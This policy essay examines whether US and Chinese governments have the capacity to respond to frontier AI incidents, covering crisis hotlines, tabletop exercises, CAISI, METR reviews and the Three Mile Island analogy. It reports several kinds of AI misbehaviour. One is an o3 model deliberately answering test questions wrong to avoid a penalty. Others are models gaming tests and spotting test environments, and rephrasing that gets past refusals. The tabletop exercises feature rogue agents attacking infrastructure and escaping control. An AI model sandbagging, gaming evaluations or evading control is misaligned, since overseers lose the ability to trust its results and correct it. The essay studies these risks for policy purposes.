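Earlier crisis lines between the two countries have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In November 2023 the two governments agreed to restore it, but they made little use of it afterward, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which summarizes reporting by the South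 China Morning Post.

By August 2024, Sullivan's diplomacy had opened or reopened channels in around 20 fields, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In China, Jake Sullivan cements a triumph of quiet diplomacy*. The two governments have had to repair the military channels repeatedly. In October 2025 their defense chiefs agreed to establish communication channels. At the September 2026 summit the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). A working group met in Washington on November 2 and 3, but the Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement.

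These cases are few, and none involved AI. The 2022 suspension is probably the most relevant, because China cut off the line to protest a US action and could do the same to the AI channel in a dispute over Taiwan or chips. A government whose own power grid is under attack has a stronger reason to keep the line open, but the other government may stay silent while its agencies work out what happened and who is allowed to admit it.

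Placing the line outside the armed forces might protect it from some military disputes, but including it in the trade talks exposes it to economic ones. Regular test calls and routine warnings about software flaws would let the two desks practice and show each government whether the other's desk answers at night.

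## Is missing capacity what limits the response?

A shortage of skilled staff, money and computing power helps explain why the US and Chinese governments find out so little about frontier AI incidents for themselves. It explains less about what they decide to do. The dispute is partly about how to define capacity. A broad definition also includes legal authority and access to models, so almost any failure would count as a lack of capacity. In the comparison below, capacity means only people, skills, money, computers and the institutions that organize them.

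| What might hold governments back | What we should then see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few skilled people and weak institutions | Leaders agree to act, but little follows | A government that acts effectively without them |
| Too little authority or political will | Good test results change few decisions | Officials who follow test results without having to |
| Immature testing methods | More money buys more tests but little more certainty | Better-funded testers who reliably predict how models behave |
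| Governments taking on work that others do better | Companies and private evaluators find dangers and act on them | Companies that ignore their evaluators or their own alarms |
| Companies' control of information | Governments respond well once they have access | Officials who have the information and don't use it |

### When leaders want to act

Asia Society argues that missing capacity limits US–China diplomacy, though it accepts that mistrust would make cooperation difficult anyway. Even when the two presidents agree, they need agencies that can test models, define thresholds and follow through. Without such agencies, an agreement between leaders creates "a channel rather than a process". The problem is greater in the United States because the leadership of its agencies changes with each administration.

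The AI incident channel fits this prediction fairly well, since the two presidents approved it but neither government has said who will answer it. But choosing an office and publishing a telephone number doesn't require a large technical staff. The delay could also mean that the two governments disagree or have other priorities.

Some people who want less regulation also support more government capacity. Salvador and colleagues, of the America First Policy Institute, argue that a small office tracking the growth of computing power could have foreseen AI's demand for electricity years earlier, giving the government time to remove rules that held back new supply. They also think only the federal government can comprehensively test models for abilities that matter to national security.

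One explanation offered for the shortage of staff is the low prestige of government work. In 2018, federal technology specialists over 60 outnumbered those under 30 by four to one. Yet the US Tech Force, a new fellowship program, attracted more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Few of them are likely to have come from frontier AI researchers, but the number suggests that slow hiring and low pay are bigger obstacles than a lack of interest.

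The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 counts against at least the simplest version of the capacity explanation. The administration took the models off the market within a day, without CAISI's active involvement. More testers might have given officials a better reason to act or to hold back, but the government was able to act without them.

### What officials lacked in crisis exercises

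*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the research institute RAND used to test how people would handle an AI emergency. Participants played the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

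At the start of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories.

The participants' choices depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If an AI agent had acted alone, they needed China's help to lock down networks before the agent spread further. They could not easily do both, so they wanted a way to analyze AI models and trace an attack quickly. They were unsure whether the government should build this ability itself or borrow it from AI companies.

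They also lacked a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, a way to shut down selected machines without shutting down everything, and a plan prepared in advance. But they identified several steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centers and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure. A government that prepared these steps beforehand would not need to work out the cause as quickly.

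RAND Europe, the British AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila ran a similar exercise in Germany, the Netherlands and France. According to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in each session. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Then a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the officials lost the influence they had held over a single developer.

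In the story, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis because they had no agreed threshold for one. They could not check what FlowGPT's developer told them about the risks. They also had a political problem that more staff would not have solved. Their own government had funded the developer and promoted it as a national champion, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake.

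Other institutions have run exercises with similar themes:

- **Two Moonshots (RAND).** Participants considered the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that those who expected a large advantage for whoever got there first wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures.
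- **Viral Uplift (RAND).** In Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, the proposals included better biological surveillance, early warning and intelligence.
- **A suspected loss of control.** Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation in which US agencies received ambiguous intelligence about an incident at a frontier laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference.
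- **A Canadian exercise.** CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full day of discussion in spring 2025 with Canada's Privy Council Office and participants from government, universities and business. It urged governments to prepare for the hardest scenarios immediately, but called its findings preliminary.

Girven, of RAND, counts 52 runs of nine AGI scenarios in about a year, in which participants spent more than 1,400 hours in total. Written studies of the subject date back to at least 2024, when *AI Emergency Preparedness* examined how well the US government could detect and respond to three kinds of AI threat, including loss of control. But in May 2026, Gruetzemacher still found very little work on what to do after an AI system has escaped control.

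These exercises reveal missing tools better than missing authority. The players start in the cabinet room, with the president waiting for their advice, whereas CAISI's specialists had trouble getting into that room in June. Players who spend two hours failing to identify an attacker will naturally ask for better ways to identify attackers. The exercises are therefore good evidence that governments lack technical capacity, but they can't show that this matters more than politics.

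### Test results that nobody has to follow

Transformer argues that CAISI already had useful expertise in the summer of 2026 and that decision-makers had little need to consult it. CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the Anthropic models' abilities before they were withdrawn. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Even a budget as large as the British institute's might not have changed this.

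Some members of Congress also think CAISI is in the wrong department. H.R. 9363, the bill to make the center permanent, would commission a study of moving it out of NIST. According to Transformer's sources, lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth may conflict with safety. The Energy Department has national-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so moving CAISI there could give it more technical capacity and more influence.

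Amos Toh of the Brennan Center objects instead to how officials use their discretion, since the administration has shown that it can force a company to comply. He told the Associated Press that decisions of such public importance "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". Giving CAISI more power inside the White House would not satisfy him if its findings stayed secret.

Some evidence suggests that test results do matter. The British institute has influence without regulatory power, and in June CAISI and the NSA got Anthropic to strengthen its fix before its models returned. Officials seem more willing to listen to testers when they have already decided to act and need to know whether a fix works.

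China's internet regulator has legal authority over AI services, but its published tests do not cover hacking or loss of control. Either the leadership has not asked for such tests or the regulator lacks the people to run them. One of the regulator's technical officials has called for more professional testing, which suggests that a lack of skill is at least part of the reason.

### The limits of testing

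Even a well-staffed agency would have trouble testing AI agents. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, criticize the common practice of reporting only whether an agent passed or failed. A score can mislead in three ways:

- **It may not measure the agent's ability.** Some hacking agents found the answers to their puzzles on blogs. An OpenAI model, o3, reasoned that it should deliberately get physics questions wrong because it would be penalized for doing too well.
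- **The ability may not carry over to real work.** Maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the solutions that pass a popular programming test.
- **A good score may hide dangerous behavior.** Customer-service agents have refunded or charged people more than twice the correct amount.

The researchers applied their method to an existing test in which agents serve airline customers. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had made the test understate by nearly 50% how consistently agents succeeded over five attempts. The logs also revealed failures that the test had missed and that could have been disastrous with real customers.

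Reading an agent's logs can catch many of these problems. Kirgis and colleagues say this costs far less than running more tests. It still takes skilled people and computing power, as METR's investigation of the July attack showed. Poor testing methods are therefore partly a reason to give government testers more resources, provided they don't use them all for more pass-or-fail tests.

The companies have similar difficulties. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that newer models can spot artificial test environments that seemed realistic to older ones. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the company, which had expected models to behave better when they knew they were being tested. However, models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use,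 so the tests were useful for comparing models.

According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic published a paper on November 13, 2026 that criticized tests based on single questions and refusal rates. A model may refuse a dangerous request at first but help after the user rephrases it several times. China's approval process relies heavily on sample questions and refusal rates, so its regulator could hire many more examiners and still miss this weakness.

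In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right for Anthropic's models as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

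The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so better access might have reduced some of their uncertainty. But the problem may also be growing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that models' ability to help with AI research was getting harder to measure.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks much of the talk about auditing AI companies is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on the existing tests because it learned to game them in training. Companies' safety claims are also too vague for an auditor to prove or disprove.

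Cotra wants outside investigators to act more like scientists, testing hypotheses and publishing as much evidence as possible. If she is right, a large government inspectorate would have few reliable standards to enforce today, but a government research team would have plenty to study. The objection that money buys little applies mostly to tests for loss of control. Tests of hacking ability are more mature, and the American and British institutes used them to compare a Chinese model with its rivals within a week of its launch.

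### Leaving the work to companies and private evaluators

If most of the expertise is in the private sector, one option is to leave the testing there. In September 2026, Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing". That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not its competitors joined.

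The best evidence for this approach is that private evaluators have already assessed uses of AI that federal testing has not. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. Neither the June executive order nor China's approval process covers models that a company uses only internally.

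METR has also disagreed with a company that gives it access. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. In November, after seeing much more private data, METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

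Critics doubt that METR can restrain a company that is free to dismiss it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to do so. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

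Anthropic's bank comparison also overlooks that a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. OpenAI's decision to continue its test after the June alert is another reason to be wary of companies policing themselves. An evaluator in the same office might have objected, but OpenAI would still have made the decision.

Amodei does not present embedded evaluators as a reason to keep government weak. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him as saying that in June he publicly urged giving the government the power to block model releases. Officials who fear that regulation would slow American companies make a more consistent case for small government, but they still need someone to judge foreign models and classified threats.

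Public and private testing could work together. Logan Koepke of the technology nonprofit Upturn asked in the Associated Press article what role remains for government testers if companies hire their own. One answer is the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for federally funded research centers to review model assessments. The centers would supply the expertise and agencies would make the final decision, as in FedRAMP, the US government's system for approving cloud services.

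### What companies keep to themselves

Governments may have enough capable staff and still not know what is happening inside an AI company. The July attack is the best example, since there is no sign that any federal official knew about OpenAI's warnings in time to act. The European officials in RAND's exercise had a similar problem. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use funding and purchasing contracts to get more information, which might be quicker than passing a law.

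Private evaluators also depend on what companies allow. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or removed parts of it, but did neither. In November, METR reported that AI had helped roughly double Anthropic's pace of development compared with earlier years. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic withheld important evidence, which it said was proprietary and could help competitors speed up their own research.

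This is a poor reason to keep evidence from a government that can protect secrets, though it may be a fair reason to keep it from competitors. Cotra points out that secrecy also hurts other developers. Researchers at rival companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public reports, which rarely contain enough detail to copy what works.

But access does not guarantee a good response. The NSA's doubts about Anthropic's models apparently led to no clear request before their release, and OpenAI misjudged its June alert despite complete access to its own systems. Access is not enough for open-weight models either. Any government can download and examine them, and CAISI and its British counterpart have done this well, but their findings do not enable anyone to withdraw a dangerous model.

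### Lessons from Three Mile Island

Asia Society compares frontier AI with nuclear technology, which eventually led the United States to create the Atomic Energy Commission and then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress split up the older commission in 1974 without a disaster to prompt it, largely because the same body was both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The Commerce Department has a similar conflict today.

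In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By then, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had specialists, inspectors and the power to shut down a reactor, yet its leaders struggled for days to learn what was happening at the plant. In 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had at first misread the problem. The industry did not pass that lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island, who made much the same mistake.

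Afterward, the NRC required plants to notify it immediately of significant events and set up an operations center staffed around the clock. It expanded an existing program so that at least two inspectors worked full time at each plant. The industry created its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to review plants and spread lessons among them. Companies probably took these private inspections more seriously because the NRC could close a plant.

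These reforms support the view that money and legal power are not enough without quick access to information. They also suggest that embedded inspectors make sense if they are government employees. But the NRC could easily impose new duties because every commercial reactor already needed its license. American AI developers do not need a license, so Congress would first have to create much of that authority.

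The inspectors also had an easier job in some respects. A reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, and engineers agree on what a dangerous temperature is. An inspector at an AI company would have to keep up with new models every few months and would have no agreed way to measure whether a model was likely to resist control.

Waiting for a disaster before giving governments the necessary powers is riskier with AI. Asia Society doubts that AI will have an equivalent of Trinity, the first nuclear test, to focus both governments' attention on the risk. An agency created after a disaster could not recall an open-weight model.
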